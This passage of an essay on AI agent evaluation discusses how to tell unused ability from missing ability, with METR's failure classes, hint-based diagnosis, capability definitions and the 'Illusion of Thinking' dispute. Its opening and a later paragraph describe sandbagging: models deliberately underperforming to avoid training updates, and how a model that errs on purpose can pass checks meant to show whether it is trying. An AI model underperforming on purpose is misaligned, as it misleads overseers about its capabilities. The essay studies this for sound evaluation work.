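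Sandbagging that a model chooses itself might differ in other ways. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without having to reason about it, and the models may not have understood that they were doing so. A model that decides to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the attempts at elicitation. So far there is limited evidence that leading models choose to underperform unprompted. Jang and colleagues told several models that they were in training. With little other information, most answered honestly or underperformed for safety reasons. The results were less reassuring when models found such information in files. Even in the version with the least information, another language model judged that 17.9% of runs showed deliberate underperformance aimed at avoiding training updates.

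None of these experiments hides the kind of ability that agents seem to leave unused most often, such as continuing to look for improvements after hours of work. Fine-tuning needs good demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended research. Taylor and colleagues add that training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt how a reasoning model has learned to think.

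## How can the causes of a failure be told apart?

An evaluator who can't fine-tune a model has to work out why an agent failed by studying the failed runs and trying variations on them that take little effort.

### METR's three classes of failure

In March 2024, METR published guidelines that sort failures by how easy they would be to fix. A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on nearly every task. A real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the current task, but that fix might cause problems on other tasks.

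| Class | Examples | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions; the agent gives up with plenty of budget left; it waits for a person to approve its plan | Correct every case, even in the final test |
| Real | The agent forgets the goal; it struggles to use information from earlier in its context; it reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it during development, then let any remaining failures count |
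| Tradeoff | The agent uses one tool too often and another too rarely; it checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Either of the above |

Evaluators use one set of tasks for development and another for the final test. When a spurious failure appears in the final test, they can fix its cause and run the task again, repair the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success.

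Similar failures can fall into different classes. Giving up on the whole task with budget left is spurious, but giving up too easily on one approach is a tradeoff, since an agent that never gives up may use its whole budget on an approach that doesn't work. Browsing the web with command-line tools when a proper browser is available is a spurious bad habit, while choosing tools well in some situations and badly in others is a tradeoff. METR's rule of thumb is that spurious habits recur in the same direction and that an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct them.

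METR's "real" failures include ones that a better scaffold would prevent, if building that scaffold would take a lot of work, so a "real" failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the capability. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not tested whether the classes are natural groups.

### What happened when METR used the classes

Later in 2024, METR applied them to 152 failed runs by GPT-4o in a simple scaffold. Reviewers identified the most important mistake in each run and classified 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. Bad reasoning was the most common type of mistake (28%), followed by bad plans (16%) and submitting an answer too early (12%). On one of the easiest tasks, the agent had to recover a word from its hash, a scrambled code that is hard to reverse. It wrote one script, then submitted "fence", apparently at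 random.

METR also tried repairing ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. The researchers rewound each run to the mistake, sampled new actions until one avoided it, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the six that still failed, the agent ended up repeating itself until it ran out of tokens.

This is modest evidence that some of these failures were easy to fix. METR chose tasks where it expected spurious failures, and it describes no comparison with simply rerunning the agent from the same point, so some of the four successes could be luck. The other six runs still failed, which shows that removing a spurious mistake often isn't enough. If 40% of all 78 spurious failures were recoverable, correcting the mistakes would turn about 31 runs into successes. Counting all 78 as successes, as the guidelines allow, would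 greatly overstate what the agent could do. METR also acknowledges the risk of understating the agent's abilities, because some fixable limitations may never appear as a specific mistake that a reviewer could correct.

In 2025, METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that the spurious failures came from tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had looked only at failures. A faulty task that let an agent pass without doing the work would have stayed in the test set.

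METR still uses the idea of a spurious failure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that evaluators choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of tasks before the main test. That description doesn't mention real failures or tradeoffs, and METR does not seem to have published a test of whether real failures and tradeoffs are distinct.

### Reading the transcript

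Labels like these are only as reliable as the evidence for them, and the transcript is the easiest evidence to get. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking exercises. About 30% of the attempts by one model, labelled B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In those attempts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent them through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. All of these attempts counted as failures to solve the exercise, although B4 had not tried to solve it.

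A transcript can therefore quickly show that an agent refused, quit or got stuck in a loop, but it is much weaker evidence of why. One of the other agents wrote to "My dearest friend" that it could not continue without access to certain files, which might have been true or an excuse. UK AISI notes that its data don't show which problems a different prompt or scaffold would solve. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises against making causal claims without an experiment. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize blamed GPT-5.5 for reopening old questions. OpenAI later showed that the scaffold was deleting the model's reasoning.

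### Checking what the model could see

The next step is to recover the exact input the model received just before it went wrong. This is hard because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the input comes partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider. The evaluator should look for shortened instructions, tool results that the scaffold cut off, and earlier reasoning that it dropped. The evaluator should also check the model's settings and whether they had the intended effect. UK AISI set reasoning to "high" for all its reasoning models, but two of them did hardly any reasoning.

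If the model never received a necessary fact, its failure is little evidence about whether it could have used that fact. The scaffold may be only partly responsible, because the model might have been able to look the fact up. If the fact was in the input, the model may not have taken it in, and activation probes can sometimes help to check this. An agent may also receive information it should not have. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one agent's prompt contained questions from the benchmark, and that the researchers discovered this only after they had finished testing the agent.

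A model may fail because the task itself is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They started with tasks that nearly every model failed, especially those where stronger models did worse, and confirmed faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had database or grading errors.

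The score was the share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models averaged 1.6% on the faulty ones. Those failures provide almost no evidence about the models. But the search began with tasks that models failed, so it had much the same bias as METR's review and could easily have missed faults that made tasks too easy.

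### Repeating the run

It's worth repeating the failed run several times before changing anything, because even an agent that succeeds on 20% of runs will fail five in a row about a third of the time.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test of human-written puzzles, shows that single results can be noisy even for recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each attempted 215 puzzles twice with identical prompts. Their overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right. Someone who had changed the prompt between runs could have credited the change with fixing about ten puzzles, even if it had no effect.

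METR runs each task in its main test six times. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Mixed results suggest that the agent has the ability but uses it unreliably, unless it could have guessed the answer. Very uneven scores can also point to a problem with the test. METR's guidelines give the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, perhaps because the software sometimes crashes or the instructions have two plausible meanings.

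Consistent failure is harder to interpret. Repeating the run rules out bad luck as the main cause, but a missing ability and a bug that always deletes the same line would both produce a score of zero on every run.

### Testing the parts of the task

If an agent fails at one part of a task even when given only that part, that part is a likely cause of the failure. If it can do each part separately, the cause is more likely to be poor organisation, low effort or something in the scaffold. Everitt and colleagues used this comparison in their blocks world.

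However, a model given a step as a separate question no longer has to choose that step, which may have been the hard part. A separate question can also be harder than the same step in context. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) split school mathematics problems into steps and tested six small models on each step alone. The models scored only 11–29% on steps that involved extracting numbers from the text, yet they solved 78–94% of the full problems, nearly all of which require the same extraction. An and colleagues treat this as a weak skill, but the separate questions were more likely badly posed. For example, "Determine the total number of eggs produced each day" is impossible to answer without the text of the original problem.

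### Changing one feature at a time

An evaluator can test a possible cause by changing one feature of the set-up, such as the prompt, the memory or the budget, and comparing several new runs with several of the original ones. For example, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a shortage of tokens was probably not holding it back.

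If changing a feature of the setup reliably removes the failure, that feature was at least part of the cause. If nothing improves, the feature may still matter, because there may be more than one obstacle. For example, if the scaffold deletes the agent's notes and also lacks a tool the agent needs, fixing either problem alone won't help, and an evaluator who tests them separately might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Trying all the plausible fixes together at least once, then removing them one by one, can help avoid this mistake.

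The same approach works for a single step within a run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that replaces one of the agent's actions with a newly sampled one, lets the run continue, and measures how much the results change. Replaying from an early step also gives the agent another chance at everything that follows, which can make the early step look more important than it was. The software has a rule to correct for this, though its developers validated it on artificial cases where they already knew the cause.

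### Graded hints and the minimum scaffolding level

If the agent still fails, the evaluator can add hints one at a time and note when it succeeds. An and colleagues do this systematically. A larger model splits each problem into steps and solves them, and the smaller model under test then receives the original problem with the answers to the first step, the first two steps, and so on. It never receives the answer to the last step. The minimum scaffolding level, k, is the smallest number of these hints that produces a correct answer:

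```
k = 0     correct with no hints
k = 1, 2, 3, ...    first correct with this many hints
k = -1    wrong with every number of hints
```

("Scaffolding" here means help with the reasoning, not the software around the model.)

An and colleagues give an example in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model must work out how much she earns. It fails without hints and when told that she uses seven eggs, but succeeds when also told that nine are left, so it needs two hints (k = 2). The researchers conclude that the model can multiply but can't combine the subtraction with the multiplication.

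Models that fail the same kind of problem can need very different amounts of help. On one group of problems about converting and adding lengths of time, Qwen2.5-7B solved 67% without hints and the rest with them. Llama-3.2-3B solved 10% without hints and still failed 59% when given every hint.

An and colleagues call problems with a k of −1 "intractable", but the term is too strong. They acknowledge that the model may have failed at the last step, which the hints never cover, or misunderstood the question. It might also have succeeded with a different kind of hint.

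A positive k is also less precise than it looks. More help often makes a model do worse. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models pieces of a longer solution and found that for 68–75% of problems, success with a certain number of pieces did not guarantee success with one more. Each level also gives the model another chance to succeed by luck. A model with a 20% chance of guessing right at each of four levels has a 59% chance of guessing right at least once. An evaluator should therefore run each level several times and look at the results across all levels, not just the first success.

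### When a hint gives the answer away

A hint reveals an ability only if the model still has to use that ability to solve the problem. "First work out how many eggs she uses" leaves all the arithmetic to the model, but "She has nine eggs left" leaves only 9 × 2, so success with the second hint shows very little about whether the model could have solved the problem.

An and colleagues tested how much the supplied answers mattered by replacing them with placeholders, so that the prompt contained the steps but not their results. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%. They take this as evidence that the hints didn't work merely by restructuring the task, which seems right, but it also means that most of the successes depended on the supplied answers. In the remaining 12% of cases, the plan alone may have been enough, although small changes in wording can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

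Control hints can rule out some other explanations for why a hint helps. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) gave six models increasingly strong hints, along with matched control hints that drew attention without providing the relevant content. Accuracy rose steadily with the real hints and stayed flat with the controls, so the content of the hints produced the gain. This doesn't show whether the content gave too much away. If a much weaker model also succeeds with the same hint, it probably did.

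Purely procedural hints are safer but may have no effect. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of three agents that had to share information to solve puzzles. It gave them three levels of advice on how to coordinate, with no information about the puzzles, and none of the levels improved GPT-5.6 Luna's results. This makes it less likely that the model failed because it did not know how to coordinate, unless the advice was poor or the model did not follow it.

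### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a command line, 50 steps and the instruction "This library program sometimes charges no fine for a late book. Find the fault." The program is 60 lines long and includes these functions:

```
def days_late(due, returned):
    return returned.day - due.day

def fine(due, returned):
    return max(0, days_late(due, returned)) * 20
```

The fault is that `.day` gives only the day of the month. For a book due on 30 March and returned on 2 April, the program calculates 2 − 30 = −28 days and charges nothing. It should charge 60p for three days.

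The agent prints the program and tests it on one book, due on 3 March and returned on 10 March. It gets the correct fine, £1.40. The agent replies that the program works and stops at step 3. In ten more runs, it does roughly the same thing every time. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but the transcripts are consistent with several other explanations.

**The scaffold hid the fault.** The evaluator checks the model's input and finds that the scaffold shows only the first 40 lines of any output. Both functions come after line 50. When the evaluator raises the limit and changes nothing else, the agent finds the fault in nine of ten runs. The original failure was spurious and is almost no evidence about whether the model can find such faults. The agent could have noticed that the program was incomplete and printed the rest, so the evaluator should also check whether the scaffold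 indicated that the output had been cut off.

**The agent stopped too early.** This time the model received the whole program. When the evaluator shows it only `days_late` and asks whether the function is correct, the model finds the fault every time. But the evaluator has already picked out the right function, so this result doesn't show that the agent could find the fault in the full program. The evaluator then adds "Do not finish until you have reproduced the problem" to the original task, and the agent succeeds in eight of ten runs. With "This program is important to the library" instead, it succeeds in one of ten. The agent was capable of the task but used that capability too little under the original prompt, which is a shortfall in goal-directedness. METR would call the failure spurious if the added sentence works across tasks, but a tradeoff if it makes the agent waste its budget on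 problems it can't reproduce.

**The agent could not find the fault.** The model again received the whole program, but the added sentence doesn't help. The agent uses all 50 steps and tests dozens of books, always with both dates in the same month. The evaluator adds three hints in turn, with ten runs at each level:

| Hint added | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The fault is in `days_late` | 0 of 10 |
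| Test a book due in one month and returned in the next | 1 of 10 |
| `.day` gives only the day of the month | 10 of 10 |

The last hint states the fault, so the ten successes show only that the model can understand an explanation of it. The model most likely can't find this kind of fault in this set-up, and METR would count the failure as real. If the agent had succeeded reliably with the second hint, the narrower diagnosis would be that it could recognise the fault once it saw a wrong fine but was bad at choosing what to test.

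## When does failure show that an ability is absent?

The evaluator of the library program could rule out bad luck, hidden output and early stopping, but nobody can try every prompt, tool and way of handling memory. So we need some other justification for saying that a model can't do something, and what would suffice depends partly on what an ability is.

### Competence and performance

Linguists also have to decide whether a failure shows a lack of knowledge. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what a speaker knows) from performance (what the speaker does on a particular occasion). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to understand it.

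In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that people who judge machines need to distinguish performance from competence, and borrows examples from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. They may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

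Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been.

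Firestone's example from AI is a 2018 study by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but were at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone considers other explanations for the failure and rejects them, because the task didn't require sharper vision than the networks had, they chose between the same two answers as people, and the task doesn't seem to favour humans, since ducklings and pigeons can do similar ones. He concludes that the failure reflects a real difference between people and networks of that kind, but allows that a more accommodating test might still prove him wrong.

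### Would it succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) defines a capability, roughly, as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried".

Harding and Sharadin reach their definition by rejecting simpler ones. Their example is Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get one vase right by luck, and he may get some wrong in a dim room even if he has the ability. This suggests that Kevin has the ability if there are some conditions in which he reliably gets vases right. Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers implicitly use this definition, but it is too broad. A model that receives the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" will reliably give the correct answer without doing the addition, so the definition would count it as able to add these numbers even if it can't.

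Their own definition therefore requires some set of conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, a scaffold) in which the model reliably succeeds *whenever its output is best explained as aimed at the task*. An evaluator can check the aim by changing the input. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but changing "+" to "plus" should not. With the "output 57" prompt, the answer stays at 57 when the numbers change, so the model is not adding.

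In practice, the evaluator asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers that were not attempts at the task, and calculates the success rate among the rest. If that rate is high under any one set of conditions, the model has the capability.

The definition makes it much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because one set-up in which the model succeeds is enough to show that it has the ability. The ability is absent only if every set-up fails, and an evaluator can try only some of them, so a verdict of "not able" is always partly a guess about the rest.

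### When it is unclear whether the model tried

Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have a will. In their sense, a model "tried" a task if the task is the best explanation of its output. This works well for plain refusals. The model that answered hacking exercises with hundreds of apologies was not trying to solve them, so those runs give almost no evidence about whether it could. Harding and Sharadin describe safety training in the same way. It makes a model much less likely to attempt hate speech, for example, but a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back, so the capability probably remained after the training.

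Agents that stop early are harder to classify. Suppose an agent quits early in 80 of 100 runs and succeeds in 18 of the other 20. Its success rate is 90% if quitting means that it didn't try, but 18% if quitting is a poor way of trying. The 90% could also be inflated, because the agent may have kept going mainly when the first steps went well. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. For open-ended research, where persistence is a large part of the work, 18% seems to describe the agent's ability better.

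Their test for trying can be too strict. In one version of the grid experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The key should make no difference to an agent that is aiming at the goal. But the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would presumably do so in about half. Taken literally, the test implies that the agent was not trying to reach the goal. Yet it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, which is hard to call an accident. Trying seems to come in degrees, as Everitt and colleagues assume when they score goal-directedness.

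The test can also be too lenient, especially with sandbagging. A model that deliberately adds one to every sum would answer 58 to "23 + 34", 59 to "24 + 34", and still 58 to "23 plus 34". It would pass both checks, so it would look like a model that tries to add and fails. If some other prompt gets honest answers from it, it correctly counts as having the ability under the definition, but the evaluator has to find that prompt first. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always show what an output was aimed at, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

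A stranger case is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it attempt a certain task. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but it never will try. Philosophers have a similar puzzle about a person who could dance, except that trying to dance makes her so nervous that she flails. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the definition could require an action that would lead to success and that the model has some real probability of producing. This seems sensible, although it makes having an ability a matter of degree too.

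### What can hide an ability

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model passed a test without understanding it, but seldom suspect that it failed one despite having the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about both directions, so the view is no longer unusual.

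Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways in which an ability can stay hidden. One is that a test may demand an extra skill, such as judging grammar explicitly as well as following it. Models often did worse when Hu and Frank asked them which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" was the better sentence than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences.

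A model may also fail because it has too little computation. One experimental model can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the researcher chooses. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

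A model may also fail at something it is able to do because one process inside the network interferes with another. Small networks trained on a kind of arithmetic can learn a general method while memorised answers still interfere with it. Their test scores improve once further training has removed the memorised answers.

Researchers often disagree about whether a demand is extra to the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched people at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without code. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the failure comes from the same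 parts of the system that produce its successes. This criterion is reasonable but very hard to apply from a model's behaviour alone. Without some such limit, a defender could excuse any failure by blaming an extra demand. Keeping track of several things at once might be an extra demand in a grammar test, but it is a large part of planning.

Comparisons with people are also complicated because people usually get more help than researchers notice. In one study, people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers ignore slips of the tongue when they judge what people know, but count every mistake against a model. Cameron Buckner calls measuring machines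 against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation".

### Whose ability does a scaffold show?

If any scaffold is allowed, we can make the opposite mistake and credit the model with work the engineer did. ARC Prize's replay of recorded human moves would have scored 100% with no model.

Harding and Sharadin's definition handles this case. The scaffold makes the same moves even when the level changes, so the moves were not aimed at solving the level. The definition has more trouble with a scaffold that sends each chess position to a chess engine and asks the language model to copy out the engine's move. The moves change when the position changes and stay the same when only the wording does. The system plays chess very well, but the language model only copies the moves.

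One answer is that an ability shown with a scaffold belongs to the whole system. Harding and Sharadin normally treat the model as the trained network alone and the scaffold as part of the conditions, but they say that an especially complex scaffold creates a new model. That usage is fine, but it doesn't settle how much the network contributed. As with hints, a simple check is to try a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If the score hardly changes, the stronger model's score isn't evidence of anything special about that model.

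*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes what a system has stored from the assistance it receives during a task, which it defines as a change in the input that reduces the work needed or improves the result. It also counts the work that went into what is stored. By this standard, notes that an agent wrote on the first level of a game are its own when it uses them on the second, provided the evaluator counts the effort of writing them. The same notes are assistance if an engineer writes them and puts them in the prompt.

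There is no agreed list of what counts as fair help, but these criteria have fairly wide support:

- **The help is general.** The engineer fixes it before seeing the particular problem, and it works on many kinds of task. People disagree about how general it must be, and the ARC Prize competition entries, built for unseen games of a known type, are a borderline case.
- **The help leaves the tested work to the model.** A calculator is fair in a test of running a business and unfair in a test of arithmetic. The dispute is then about which ability the test is for, and researchers often don't say.
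- **The help suits the comparison.** If people got instructions and practice, models should too. It is less clear what to do about advantages that are hard to take away from people, such as remembering what they were just thinking.

Researchers also disagree about whether every model should get the same help. HELM, a large set of language-model tests, uses the same prompts for every model because its developers consider prompts part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin would give each model the prompt that suits it best, because a shared prompt can hold some models back more than others. Their argument is stronger for claims about ability, though HELM's approach makes more sense for claims about what an ordinary user will get.

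Fine-tuning complicates the question because it changes the network itself. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned network as a different model, but add that if very little training produces an ability, the original model probably had it already.

The fair conclusion to draw from a failure also depends on why someone is asking. Suppose a perfect filter blocks every dangerous reply from a chatbot. Harding and Sharadin would say that the model keeps its general ability to produce such replies but lacks the ability within that product. A customer only needs to know what the model can do within the product, but anyone worried that a thief might copy the model and run it without the filter needs to know about its general ability.

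### The inference in numbers

How much a failure should change someone's mind depends on how often the test would reveal the ability if it were there. Call this the detection rate, and assume that a model without the ability never passes by luck. Bayes' theorem then gives:

```
                              prior x (1 - detection rate)
chance ability is     =  --------------------------------------------
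present after failure    prior x (1 - detection rate) + (1 - prior)
```

The prior is how likely the ability seemed before the test. Suppose it was 50%. If the test detects the ability only 30% of the time, the chance after a failure is (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5), or 41%. The failure has barely changed anything. If the test detects the ability 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. Other priors give quite different answers:

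| Chance before the test | After failing a test with 30% detection | After failing a test with 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 29% |

Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence that an ability is absent, but only if they have different weaknesses. If the chance that a model has the ability starts at 50%, and each test would detect the ability 30% of the time if it were present, failing three independent tests lowers that chance to 26%. If all three tests use a scaffold that deletes the same necessary information, the second and third failures add almost no evidence, and the chance stays near the 41% it reached after the first.

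The detection rate is usually unknown. Experiments with password-locked models give some idea of it, but their results range from nearly complete recovery to almost none, depending on how the researchers hid the ability. An evaluator who reports a failure is therefore relying on a guess, stated or not, about how good the test is.

Repeating a run helps estimate how often a model succeeds in one set-up. If a model fails 30 times out of 30, its success rate is probably below about 10%, because a model that succeeded 10% of the time would have only a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. These estimates assume that the runs are independent and, more importantly, apply only to that set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 played one ARC-AGI-3 game well only when it could search its history, so another thousand runs without that help might have measured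 its failure rate very precisely without showing that it could play well.

A low success rate can still matter. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 21% chance of failing 30 runs in a row, but someone who can run it 100 times and recognise a correct result is almost certain to get at least one. Harding and Sharadin say that the reliability needed to credit a model with an ability depends on the ability, and that a single success may be worrying enough for some harmful abilities.

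### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known recent argument that models lack an ability because they fail a task came from researchers at Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of gradually increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. The model had to write out every move without tools, within a limit of 64,000 tokens.

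The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at about 7 or 8 disks. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Even putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models may face "fundamental barriers".

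A few days later, Lawsen (2025) published a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus had written. Its clearest point concerns another puzzle, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple researchers included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. A test that nobody can pass has a detection rate of zero, so by the formula above, failing it does not change the probability that the ability is present.

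Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of tokens, or believed they were. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes some 82,000, which exceeds the limit. The limit therefore can't explain a collapse at 8 disks, as Lawsen acknowledges after correcting an earlier version of the calculation. He now argues that the models chose to stop early, and cites one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he could afford only a few trials.

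The revised Apple paper answers some of these objections well. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before length was a problem. The researchers had also kept only answers in the requested format, which may have excluded those that stopped partway. They dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and pointed out that models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

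Occasional slips at a constant rate don't explain the models' failures on larger puzzles very well. Such slips can look like a sudden collapse even if the model's reasoning hasn't changed, because a model that gets 99% of moves right would complete 31 moves 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. Yet if the typical first error at move 40 reflected a constant risk of about 1 in 40 per move, the model would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks less than half the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at 5 disks. So the risk of a mistake per move seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle, which supports the Apple researchers' view that accumulated slips weren't the whole cause. The models also thought less on harder puzzles, which might be part of the reason, and that could reflect a lack of effort as easily as a lack of ability.

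Much of the remaining disagreement is about which ability was being tested. Shojaee and colleagues compare their ban on tools to a maths exam where students must work by hand so that the teacher can see whether they understand. Millière and Rathkopf had used a similar example to make the opposite point, with a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. Lawsen's programs show that the models could produce a correct general method, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled the method. Changing the puzzle's rules would help separate recall from understanding.

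The evidence indicates that early 2025 models could not reliably write out a few hundred correct Tower of Hanoi moves in one go without tools. It doesn't show that they could not work out how to solve the puzzle. Their failure on the river puzzle with three pairs is more troubling, because that puzzle was short and solvable, and Lawsen doesn't discuss it. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seldom seen larger versions of the river puzzle because these are rare on the web. If so, the models relied more on familiar solutions than a good general planner would.

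### The claim that language models can't plan

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues, is part of a longer dispute. In 2022, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues published a set of planning tests in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. A 2024 follow-up on OpenAI's o1 had a more cautious title, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (LRM stands for "large reasoning model"). *The Illusion of Thinking* cites the follow-up as showing that reasoning models such as o1 did significantly better than earlier models, then presents its own evidence of a limit.

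o1 undermined the inference from the models in the 2022 paper to language models in general, but it would be unfair to say that it refuted the paper. o1 was a different model with different training, and the older models may well have been unable to do those tasks under any reasonable set-up. Firestone was careful about the same kind of inference and limited his conclusion to particular kinds of image network.

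Theory gave a reason to expect language models to have trouble with planning. Millière and Rathkopf cite a proof that models of the usual design can't solve many problems that require sequential steps if they have to answer immediately. A proof is the strongest evidence of inability because it covers every prompt. But this proof applies only to immediate answers, and reasoning models write many tokens before answering, each of which increases what they can compute.

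Newer evidence makes the general claim hard to defend. GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of the ARC-AGI-3 games it was tested on when the scaffold kept the model's reasoning, usually in fewer actions than people needed. That is difficult to do without planning. Researchers have also found signs of planning inside much weaker models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites several studies in which models chose later words before writing the words leading up to them.

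A game gives feedback after every move, whereas a planning test may require the whole plan in advance, so the ARC-AGI-3 results don't settle how well current models would do without feedback. But even if they can't write a long plan without any feedback, that is a much narrower failing than being unable to plan, and people often can't do it either.

### METR and o1

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities especially need to know what a model can't do before people start using it. In September 2024, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini on autonomous tasks and on AI research. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

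METR's reasons were that the models' reasoning and planning looked strong in the transcripts, that a small amount of work on the scaffold had improved the results substantially, and that many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The first scaffold must have had a low detection rate if so little work raised the scores that much, and METR had no reason to think that the improvements would have stopped when its access ended.

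I think METR was right to leave the question open, but the result is worrying for anyone who hopes to use such tests as a warning. If finding a good set-up takes longer than the testing period, the warning may come only after the model is released.

By its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR was instead setting upper bounds by estimating what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months, based on the trend in time horizons and experience with earlier systems. This method does not depend on interpreting each failure, and it leaves a margin for some improvement in elicitation. But the trend consists of measured scores, so if the same weakness in the scaffolds had held back every model by a similar factor, the trend would look just as smooth and the bound would be too low.

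## How should such an evaluation be designed and reported?

Evaluators need to decide what an evaluation is for before choosing a set-up. A common minimal scaffold is suitable for comparing models, because if it lowers their performance by a similar factor, it has little effect on their ranking. But it also makes an upper bound on capability too low, so a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs strong elicitation.

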